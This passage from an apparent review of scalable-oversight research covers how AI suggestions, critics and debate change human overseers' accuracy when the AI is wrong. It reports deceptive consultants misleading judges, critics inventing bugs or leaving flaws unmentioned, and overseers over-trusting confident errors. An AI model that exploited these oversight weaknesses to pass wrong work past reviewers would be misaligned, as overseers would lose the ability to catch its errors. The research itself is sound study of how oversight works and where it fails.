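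Routing doesn't remove the harm from assistance either. The system keeps the model's answer to most questions, so any gain in people's accuracy where the model is right makes little difference. After routing, accuracy on questions the model got wrong was still 7.2 points lower when raters had candidate answers than when they were unaided. With delegation, it was 1.7 points lower, which was not significant.

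Byun and Wilder (2026) note in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that people routinely fail to achieve such gains in practice, even when a model gives them useful information.

### Why only one study found a loss

One reason is that Xu's raters, like people reading the hardest mammograms, were less accurate without help, so their accuracy had less room to fall. On questions the model got wrong, unaided individuals in Xu's study were right only 19.3% of the time, while the majority in Shi's study was right about 37% of the time.

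This *floor effect* probably isn't the whole explanation. Where Sonnet was wrong, candidate answers reduced people's correct answers by about 44%. The same proportional loss in Xu's study would have lowered raters' accuracy from 19.3% to about 11%, a drop of 8.5 points. The study's 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, which excludes a drop that large.

The choice of questions probably matters too. Xu and colleagues gave help only on questions where the model had low confidence, while Shi and colleagues gave it on all of them. When a model is unsure between two answers, it may well list the right one second, where a rater can find it. When it is confidently wrong, it may leave out the right answer or, as with the message about gender, explain it so weakly that nobody chooses it. Selecting only low-confidence questions excludes most of these confident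 errors.

The assistance also differed, as GPT-5-mini could search the web and run code when it wrote suggestions for Xu's raters, whereas Shi's assistants could not search. Xu's unaided raters could also use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. If many did, their answers already contained some AI errors, and the comparison would underestimate the harm from the suggestions. Xu's study had only 76 model-wrong questions, so it could have been too small to detect a loss of a point or two.

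Shi's data could help decide between these explanations. The researchers recorded the models' confidence, so they could check whether assistance harmed people's judgement less on errors the model was unsure about. If the harm almost disappears on those errors, Xu's and Shi's results are compatible, and most of the danger comes from the models' confident errors.

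## AI critics and AI debaters as aids to the overseer

The assistants in Shi's and Xu's studies mostly supplied answers and reasons to accept them, so when the model was wrong, it often led people towards the error. Two other designs give the overseer reasons to doubt an answer. An AI *critic* lists flaws in a piece of work for the overseer to check. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the overseer decides which is right. If these designs work as intended, they should help most on assistant-wrong cases, where there is a real flaw to point out.

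### Training a model to find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early critic built at OpenAI. The researchers first trained a language model to imitate short human-written summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The model then summarised new texts, people critiqued its summaries, and the researchers trained it to imitate the critiques. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was actually in a video game.

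The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, so the critic had no information that the writer lacked. The critiques could still be useful, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it.

To test the critic, the researchers asked paid workers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. People had written some of the summaries to be misleading, with a flaw that was hard to detect.

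| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which workers reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Planted flaws that workers found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws in misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The first row alone would be weak evidence. The researchers made the model write critiques even of perfect summaries, so workers might have reported more flaws simply because they believed bad critiques. The results for planted flaws largely remove this concern. Workers found 18 percentage points more of these flaws with the critic (95% interval about 4 to 32, estimated from the study's standard errors), and the share of complaints that were valid hardly changed.

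Two years later, another OpenAI team built CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic for computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. The researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractors then rated several AI critiques of the altered code, which was fairly easy because they knew where the bug was. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained the critic to write critiques that this model would score highly.

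The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. For naturally occurring bugs in code written by ChatGPT, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63% of the time.

Neither the planted bugs nor the natural bugs are a fair sample of what an overseer needs to catch. The planted bugs were severe and hard to find, but people invented them, and a model's own mistakes may look quite different. Human raters had already noticed all the natural bugs. Natural bugs that people tend to overlook, where a critic would be most valuable, had little chance of appearing in either set.

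### People and critics together

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Someone who believes such a report may reject good code that they would otherwise have accepted.

McAleese and colleagues tested whether people could filter out CriticGPT's invented bugs and trivial complaints by giving contractors its critique as a first draft to edit. The edited reviews contained fewer of both than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than reviews by people working alone. They covered more of the serious problems than the unaided reviews, but were no more complete than CriticGPT's critiques. Contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

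The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique beside it, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have accepted a plausible but wrong critique. But a fourfold difference is large enough to suggest that the critic found many real problems that the first raters had missed.

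### Flaws that the critic misses

An overseer whose critic misses a flaw is in much the same position as a mammogram reader whose software leaves a cancer unmarked, except that the critic will usually have raised other complaints. Saunders's model produced critiques for every summary, and CriticGPT made about four comments on each answer. An overseer who has worked through these comments may feel that the review is finished.

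Neither study reports how often people found flaws that the critic had missed, and the averages can't settle it. Suppose Saunders's critic named the planted flaw in a share *c* of the misleading summaries, and that workers always accepted those critiques. Let *m* be the share of the remaining flaws that they found by themselves. Then

$$
0.45 = c + (1-c)\,m
$$

If *c* was 25%, workers found 27% of the flaws that the critic missed, the same as the overall rate without help. If *c* was 40%, they found only 8%. The same average improvement could therefore hide either no loss or a very large one. (Flaws that the critic misses may also be harder for people, so a low value of *m* would not prove harm without a comparison on the same summaries.)

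Saunders and colleagues collected the data needed for that comparison. They gave each summary to one person with the critic and another without it, and published both the critiques people saw and the flaws they reported. Anyone could use this data to find the misleading summaries where the critic missed the planted flaw, then compare how people did on them with and without the critic. The model is very old now, but this would still test the problem directly.

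Workers may have searched less on their own when they had the critic. They reported about 50% more flaws overall than unaided workers, but they adopted about as many from the critic as unaided workers found in total, so they wrote only about half as many critiques themselves. Many of the critiques they didn't write may have duplicated the critic's, in which case nothing was lost.

The closest thing to a test with people is in an appendix to McAleese's study. For difficult programming competition problems, the researchers paired a program that worked with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program without running either, and some saw critiques of both. The critic had trouble finding the bugs in these programs, and its critiques did not significantly change how often contractors chose correctly.

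This is mildly reassuring, because a critic that mostly failed did not noticeably harm people's judgement. But the contractors knew that one of the two programs had to be wrong, so they couldn't conclude from a lack of serious criticism that both were fine. An overseer checking a single program can easily conclude from a lack of serious criticism that the program is fine.

### Which flaws go unmentioned

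AI critics miss some kinds of error more than others. In training, CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests of newer AI reviewers on Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found five textbook mistakes, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. In another test, recognising the bugs took specialist knowledge that the code didn't reveal, and detection rates for four models from three families ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In one case, the AI reviewer raised a plausible concern instead of the actual problem.

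This test had no human reviewers, but its results suggest where they are most needed. Someone who knows the business rule a program is supposed to follow may notice a violation that looks normal to a model. If that person only skims the program because an AI review found no problems, the organisation loses the check it was least able to replace.

Models can detect some flaws that they don't mention. Saunders and colleagues asked their model both to estimate whether an answer was flawed and to explain the flaw. Its estimates were better than its explanations, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Showing overseers the estimate too might therefore help, by warning them that something may be wrong even when the critique mentions nothing serious. In McAleese's study, however, models trained only to detect altered code poorly predicted what the critic would find. In the 10% of cases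 where the largest of these detection models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### AI reviewers in software and science

AI reviewers are now common in software development, but recent research on them mostly concerns the comments they make. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, and found that 56% dismissed or flagged inaccurate AI comments and 51% endorsed accurate ones. Developers also used AI to decide which parts of a change to focus on. Flaws that the AI misses are a greater risk in this second use, because a person may never look closely at the code it passes over. The survey did not measure missed bugs.

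In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' computer code. One thought that a human reviewer would never have opened the raw code where the AI found a problem, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. An AI reviewer could add a great deal by checking material that people don't. But another scientist, who said a criticism seemed correct, admitted to not having read all the code and so could not be sure whether the authors had dealt with the problem elsewhere. The scientists were judging finished reviews, so their comments don't show whether reading one would have led them to find more or fewer flaws themselves.

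In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky (2026) had weaker AI models judge a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In two pairings of models that met neither condition, the critic did not help. The judge verified answers less often after a critic had commented, by tens of percentage points, and treated the comments as testimony to summarise. People may behave differently, but a similar experiment could record how often they run the code or open the source before and after a critic comments.

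Elasky also found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a longer exchange in which the model defended its answer. This matters for debate, which takes more resources because it normally has several rounds of argument.

### How debate is supposed to expose errors

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the usual version, two equally capable AIs each defend one of two possible answers to a question. They present arguments and reply to each other, typically for about three rounds, and then a judge chooses an answer. Developers could reward the winner, so that the AIs learn to make arguments that hold up against an opponent's rebuttals.

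Proponents of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A model arguing alone for a wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it, and the judge may not know what to ask for. In a debate, the model's opponent has the incentive and the ability to find and explain that evidence, so the judge may need to assess only one disputed step.

The method also requires an opponent with knowledge that supports the right answer. If a model is lying, another copy of it can use the knowledge they share to expose the lie. But if the model is honestly mistaken, the other copy may share the mistake and have few arguments for the right answer it must defend.

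### People judging debates

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people standing in for future AI systems. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story and argued over a difficult question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations from the story. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single human consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also ran both with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

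In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with a later version of GPT-4 and chose the most persuasive of 16 arguments for each turn. The table covers only human judges.

| Who argued | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
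| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points when the arguers were skilled people or GPT-4-Turbo, and both differences were statistically significant. GPT-4 was the exception, apparently because it argued so poorly for wrong answers. Human judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended a right one. Human consultants were much better at defending wrong answers and deceived the judges 40% of the time.

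The judges' mistakes support the reasoning behind debate. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in human consultancies to judges failing to get important evidence from a dishonest consultant, and Khan and colleagues found this problem in 74% of their consultancy errors. An opposing debater can quote the missing passage. The most common problem in debates was that the debater with the right answer used the evidence poorly, which should happen less often as debaters improve.

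AI judges were less accurate than people in Khan's study, scoring 48% unaided, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. As the arguments became more persuasive, the AI judges' accuracy rose in debate but fell in consultancy. The debate result is encouraging because companies train models on human approval, which may make them more persuasive.

Khan and colleagues also tried removing the arguments and keeping only the verified quotations. Their AI judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and did worst with arguments alone. Jain's human fact-checkers likewise did best with selected evidence and no verdict. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from selecting evidence for each side rather than from the arguing.

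### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Real assistants are usually right much more than half the time, and Michael's human consultancies show how much this matters when comparing average accuracy. Judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74% then implies about 88% when the consultant defended the right one, if the two groups were equal in size. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time, the average would have been

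$$
0.9 \times 88\% + 0.1 \times 60\% \approx 85\%
$$

That is slightly higher than the 84% for debate. Debate's advantage in average accuracy would have disappeared, even though judges would still have caught many more wrong answers with it. (Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably also have trusted it more, which would raise the 88% and lower the 60%.)

Assigning wrong answers also changes the mix of questions on which an AI defends one. If researchers assign the wrong answer, the question may be quite easy and the AI may know the right answer. If the AI chooses the wrong answer itself, the question is probably harder than average. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges were less accurate against wrong answers the consultant had chosen than against those the researchers had assigned.

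### When the model defends its own answer

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used AI models in place of human judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and that model and three weaker ones judged. The researchers compared open consultancy with *open debate*, in which one copy of the model defends its own answer and another copy defends the alternative. The judges weren't told which debater was defending the model's own answer.

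In open consultancy, judges accepted the model's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate when the model's answer was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. This shift in errors is the opposite of the one that explanations produced in Jain's experiment.

Part of this change could come from greater scepticism alone. A judge who stopped believing the model and decided by coin toss would also catch more wrong answers. Youden's index, which Povyakalo and colleagues used to score mammogram readers, can separate scepticism from discernment. Here it is the judge's accuracy when the model is right plus the accuracy when it is wrong, minus 1, so a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0. The index was close to 0 in open consultancy, because judges accepted right and wrong answers about equally often. Discernment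 did improve in open debate, where the index rose because judges gained much more accuracy on wrong answers than they lost on right ones.

Average accuracy did not necessarily improve, because the model was usually right. The last column of the table gives the number of points judges must gain on wrong answers to make up for each point they lose on right ones. This number follows from the share of answers that were right.

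| Type of question | Model's own answer right | Gain needed per point lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with the article hidden from the judge | 88% | 7.3 points |
| Knowledge, mathematics and logic | 84% | 5.3 points |
| Questions with images | 71% | 2.4 points |

On the reading questions, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On the other two types of question, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. A company that compared only these averages might reject debate, although debate was better at exposing the model's mistakes.

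Debate did less well when compared with a judge working without any arguments. It clearly helped when the judge could not see the article, but a judge who could read the article did better still. On questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, an older Gemini model did not gain significantly, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. The study did not sort the unaided judges' answers by whether the debaters' model was right, so it doesn't show whether debate caused over-reliance.

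Pointing out a flaw also doesn't help if the judge can't follow the explanation. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael's experiments knew nothing about the stories beforehand, but real overseers often start with a belief. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges with opposing views about COVID-19 assessed claims about it, and debate again beat consultancy.

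*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, with consultancy.

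The improvement is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. At those sizes, debate's 8.9-point lead in final score has a rough 95% interval from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 points in favour of debate. The debate group also started well below the 50% expected from guessing. People who are partly guessing tend to move back towards 50% when they answer again, even without a debate, and the group's final score was not clearly above 50%.

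Combining several people's answers after the debate worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to confident answers, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further benefit.

With AI judges, debate sometimes strengthened a false belief. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a wrong view of each topic, and its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. Consultancy raised Claude's accuracy from 11% to 21%, and debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. An instruction to a model is a poor substitute for a belief that a person holds, but these results are relevant to what Recchia and colleagues call implicit consultancy. An overseer who already trusts the model's answer may read a debate mainly for reasons to keep believing it.

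Some judges may do better when AIs cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step and the judge assessed the result. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest AI judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The method is weak at catching shared errors, because two models that make the same mistake have no disagreement to resolve, whereas debate makes one of them argue for the other answer.

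### Missing measurements

AI critics help human overseers find more flaws, though some of the flaws reported are invented. Debate helps people resist a consultant told to defend a wrong answer. The evidence that debate helps a judge catch a model's own mistakes comes from tests with AI judges. Short tests that gave people arguments for both sides have been less encouraging. Jain's opposing outputs made no significant difference, and Recchia's opening arguments did not significantly improve accuracy.

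None of these debate experiments compared people's accuracy with and without debate on questions where the model itself had chosen the wrong answer. Michael's and Khan's could hardly have detected over-reliance anyway, because their judges could not read the stories and so had very little unaided accuracy for a misleading argument to reduce. A stricter test would use overseers who can look things up and are fairly good at the task alone, and randomly assign them to work unaided, with the model's own argument, or with an open debate. The equivalent test for critics would use flaws that the critic is known to miss, and tell overseers only that the critic usually finds most flaws.

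## Why the losses gather where the assistant is wrong

Enough experiments measured people's accuracy with and without help to compare how they did when the assistant was right and when it was wrong. The comparison also includes two other sources. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave people a simulated AI that suggested lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed earlier experiments on art, dermatology and trip planning, in which people answered a question, saw an AI's advice and answered again.

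The table gives changes in percentage points. The last three rows compare each person's answers before and after the advice, and the other rows compare people with and without help.

| Task | What made cases "hard" | Help | Change when the assistant was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | Assistant-wrong, but easy for people | Alerts | +13 | −38 |
| Mammograms, older software, all 50 readers | Assistant-wrong | Prompts | +2 (not significant) | −2 (not significant) |
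| Mammograms, older software, six ablest readers | Human-hard (−14.5 on difficult cancers) | Prompts | not significant | not significant |
| Mammograms, modern AI | Assistant-wrong | Prompts with scores | not reported | −32 on missed cancers, +18 on false alarms |
| Debt claims | Assistant-wrong | Verdict with citations | gain | small loss |
| Fact-checking | Low-confidence | Evidence alone | +8 | +3 (not significant) |
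| Fact-checking | Low-confidence | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | about +15 | about −16 |
| Claims written to mislead | Assistant-wrong | Passages | +18 | +5 |
| Claims written to mislead | Assistant-wrong | Explanation with verdict | +26 | −14 |
| Mixed questions | Low-confidence | Two suggested answers | +17 | +5 (not significant) |
| Safety-related questions | Assistant-wrong | Up to three suggested answers | +7 | −16 |
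| Safety-related questions | Assistant-wrong | Subtask delegation | +12 | −14 |
| Meals | Assistant-wrong | Suggestion with explanation | about +32 | −41 |
| Meals | Assistant-wrong | The same, with a step that makes people think | about +27 | −22 |
| Art | Assistant-wrong | Advice after a first answer | not reported | −17 |
| Dermatology | Assistant-wrong | Advice after a first answer | not reported | −7 |
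| Trip planning | Assistant-wrong | Advice after a first answer | not reported | −2 |

The child-welfare hotline study, the experiments in which people questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the human tests of critics and debate are left out here. Each was excluded because it either had no unaided group working on the same cases or did not sort the cases by whether the assistant was right.

People mostly gained accuracy when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell most among people who saw a verdict or could treat the lack of an alert as one. People who saw only evidence had no detectable loss. The raters who answered mixed questions for Xu and colleagues did not lose accuracy either, even though they saw suggested answers, but their accuracy had little room to fall.

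### A loss that perfect reasoning would also produce

Anyone who gives an assistant some weight will do worse on the cases where it misleads them. Suppose an overseer has to choose between two answers. They score each piece of evidence, with a positive number if it favours the first answer and a negative number if it favours the second. Let $\ell_H$ be the score of the overseer's own evidence and $\ell_A$ the score of the assistant's. The overseer gives each a weight, adds them up and picks the first answer if the total is positive:

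$$
\text{total} = w_H\,\ell_H + w_A\,\ell_A
$$

If the first answer is correct but the assistant's evidence points to the second, $\ell_A$ is negative, and any positive weight on it lowers the total. The only change this can make to the answer is from right to wrong. The reverse holds when the assistant's evidence points to the correct answer. A perfect reasoner would still use the assistant, because the gains outweigh the losses, but would do worse with it than without it on the cases where the assistant's evidence is misleading.

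This depends on what the evidence supports rather than on the assistant's verdict. That may be why evidence alone did no detectable harm in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

Sensible reliance on an AI can cause a very large loss on the questions it gets wrong. In the meal experiment, the AI was right on 75% of questions, while people working alone found the right ingredient to replace 42% of the time. Someone who could not tell when the AI was wrong would do best by always following it. They would score 75% overall but 0% on the AI's errors, where unaided people scored 49%. Participants who saw the AI's suggestions scored 56% overall and 8% on its errors. Their loss on those errors was the largest in the table, but they would have scored higher overall by relying on the AI more.

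They did have a way to tell, though. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and when the AI was wrong, the list was missing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A careful person could have noticed this by looking at the picture.

So a loss on assistant-wrong cases does not prove that people are biased. A fall in overall accuracy is better evidence, because extra information can't make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average. Their gains have to pay for their losses:

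$$
P(\text{assistant right}) \times \text{gain} \;\geq\; P(\text{assistant wrong}) \times \text{loss}
$$

A perfect reasoner who knows how reliable the assistant is should also do at least as well as the assistant alone.

Few of the results in the table clearly violate the inequality. When Shi and colleagues tested suggested answers, the losses slightly outweighed the gains, but only because of one dataset on which the assistant often could not search the web. The clearest violation is in Jain's results, where practised fact-checkers would have done better to ignore the fullest display.

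The debt-claim reviewers did about as well as one could hope. Worledge and colleagues found that, on six of the seven legal requirements, people with the assistant were more accurate than both unaided people and the assistant alone, though their lead over the assistant was not statistically significant. These reviewers still lost some accuracy where the assistant was wrong, as one would expect even of very good reviewers.

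### Counting the same evidence twice

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe a specific way people might combine evidence badly. In their model, evidence consists of separate cues. For a physics question, a cue might be a relevant principle or a telltale feature of one of the answers. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may have some in common.

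The *capability* of the person ($\tau_H$) or the AI ($\tau_A$) measures how informative their cues are. *Overlap* ($\lambda$) is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A perfect reasoner allows for the overlap by using these weights:

$$
w_H = \frac{\tau_H - \lambda\tau_A}{\tau_H - \lambda^2\tau_A}
\qquad
w_A = \frac{\tau_H(1-\lambda)}{\tau_H - \lambda^2\tau_A}
$$

If the person already has all of the AI's cues, $\lambda$ is 1 and the AI's weight is zero, because the AI adds nothing. People can depart from these weights in two ways. They can underestimate the overlap. Ignoring it completely, which Kong and colleagues call *correlation neglect*, amounts to treating $\lambda$ as 0. They can also discount the AI by multiplying $w_A$ by a *trust* level below 1, where 1 is full trust.

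Whatever weights the person uses, the combined evidence favours the right answer by an average amount $m$ and varies from case to case with variance $v$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
m &= \tau_H w_H + \tau_A w_A \\
v &= 2\tau_H w_H^2 + 2\tau_A w_A^2 + 4\lambda\tau_A w_H w_A
\end{aligned}
$$

The person's accuracy is then $\Phi(m/\sqrt{v})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. The last term of $v$ comes from the shared cues. Counting them twice makes the person's total vary more, so misleading cues reduce accuracy more.

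Take a person with a capability of 2, an AI with a capability of 0.5, and full trust. The person alone scores $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. If there is no overlap, both weights are 1 and the person with the AI scores

$$
\Phi\left(\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{5}}\right) = \Phi(1.118) = 86.8\%
$$

If the overlap is complete and the person ignores it, both weights are still 1, but the shared cues add to the variation:

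$$
\Phi\left(\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{7}}\right) = \Phi(0.945) = 82.8\%
$$

The same assumptions also give the person's accuracy separately for cases the AI gets right (69% of them) and cases it gets wrong.

| | Overall | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, person alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| No overlap, with the AI | 86.8% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Complete overlap, person alone | 84.1% | 91.2% | 68.4% |
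| Complete overlap, with the AI | 82.8% | 95.0% | 55.4% |

With no overlap, the person reasons perfectly and still loses almost 10 points on the AI's errors. With complete overlap, a perfect reasoner would ignore the AI and lose nothing, while the person who counts the cues twice loses 13 points. A researcher who looked only at the AI's errors would see two similar losses and could not tell which person was making a mistake. But the first person gains 8 points and the second gains only 4.

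In this example, the AI starts to do harm when the overlap exceeds 62.5%. A more capable AI can do more harm than a less capable one. With complete overlap, an AI with a capability of 0.1 would lower the person's accuracy to 83.6%, while one with a capability of 0.5 would lower it to 82.8%. Trusting the AI less offers some protection. Someone who gave the more capable AI half the weight would score 83.7% instead of 82.8% with complete overlap, but 86.2% instead of 86.8% with no overlap.

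Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They analysed 2,199 cases in which a person answered alone, saw a response from one of two old models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

Double-counting did not appear to be a major problem. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the results ruled out complete correlation neglect. Too little trust was a bigger problem, since people gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the ideal weight. People scored 85.1% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed it 92% of the time and scored 87.7%.

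With Llama, though, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than people did. The rule used only the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question, while people could also read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning. They were evidently somewhat able to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and a model that gives the AI one fixed weight doesn't account for that.

Double-counting seems more likely when a person and an AI examine the same picture. Mammogram readers and their software missed many of the same cancers, as one would expect if they relied on similar cues. Kong and colleagues suggest applying their method to radiologists who read X-rays with and without AI, which would be a fairer test of the idea than exam questions.

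### Checking takes effort

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect reasoner with unlimited time, but real overseers have limited time. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of the assistant's errors. If the assistant is wrong on 20% of cases, an overseer who checks everything will catch an error every 20 minutes on average. If it is wrong on 1%, they will catch one about every seven hours. An overseer who stops checking may be using their time sensibly, at least from their own point of view, because the harm from a missed error often falls on someone else.

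The flight simulator study fits this explanation best, because the students could get everything the aid told them from their own gauges and map. A perfect reasoner with unlimited attention would have lost nothing when the aid failed to announce an event. But the students had other work to do, and leaving the gauges to the aid let them respond correctly to more events in total. They missed the unannounced events because they had stopped looking, which neither double-counting nor a sensible weighing of evidence explains.

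When the software leaves a mammogram unmarked, even a careful reader has some reason to be less suspicious. How much less depends on how often the software misses cancers. In the recent experiment with experienced readers, the researchers deliberately included many cases where the AI failed. A reader who trusted the software the right amount for an ordinary clinic would look far too trusting in that experiment. The loss is real, but it's hard to say how much of it came from mistakes in reasoning.

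Suggested answers can also let people avoid working out an answer themselves. Xu and colleagues found that raters did this on tedious questions. Raters also tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. It is hard to see this as careful weighing, since reading the second suggestion takes little extra time.

But more effort does not always help. In Jain's experiment, a bonus made unaided people more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw its reasoning and verdict still did badly on them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports something similar among 36 people who supervised AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the agents' work, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task,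 although they caught defects much more often on some than on others. A visible failure could make them look more closely, but the effect didn't always last. They were already checking, so telling them to try harder would probably have achieved little.

### Making people decide first

If people follow an assistant because its answer saves them effort, making them think before they can use the answer might help. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to do this with 199 people recruited online. One group had to choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another had to click a button to see the suggestion. A third waited 30 seconds for it, with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image.

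The table combines these three groups and compares them with people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The figures for questions the AI got right are rough estimates from the study's averages.

| Found the right ingredient to replace | Alone | Immediate suggestion | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

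The extra step removed nearly half of the loss on the AI's errors. People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 48% of the time instead of 64%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also seem to have used its correct suggestions a little less. A company that measured only average accuracy would see no reason to add the extra step, especially since people found the designs that included it more complex.

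The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. On a stricter measure, which also required people to pick the best replacement, only those who said they enjoy demanding thinking did significantly better when the AI was wrong, and they improved only from 2% to 11%.

Other experiments confirm that deciding first is not enough to protect people from wrong advice. When radiologists read a mammogram before seeing an altered AI recommendation, they still switched from a correct answer about a third of the time. Everyone in the art and dermatology experiments that Liu reanalysed also answered before seeing any advice. In each experiment, five of the 24 pieces of advice were wrong. On those five, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0% among the 244 people in the art experiment, and from 51.0% to 43.9%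 among the 223 people in the dermatology experiment, who averaged 15.5 years' experience in the field.

These losses may be underestimates. People who know advice is coming may put less work into their first answers, and neither figure includes a comparison with people who never expected help.

The dermatology group lost less partly because they changed their minds less. They kept a correct answer against wrong advice 85% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice only 10% of the time. In the art experiment, the figures were 67% and 31%. The people in that experiment who best resisted wrong advice also tended to be less accurate when the advice was right. They seem to have differed more in how much they trusted the AI than in how well they could tell good advice from bad. If so, making people more sceptical would lead them to accept less wrong advice but also to reject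 more correct advice.

Trip planning is an exception to the pattern. On problems where the AI's advice was wrong, people's accuracy fell only from 47.3% in their first answers to 45.7% in their final ones. Final accuracy on these problems ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but nearly all of that variation was already present in the first answers. Looking only at final answers would have made bad advice seem far more damaging on complex problems.

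### Learning when to trust

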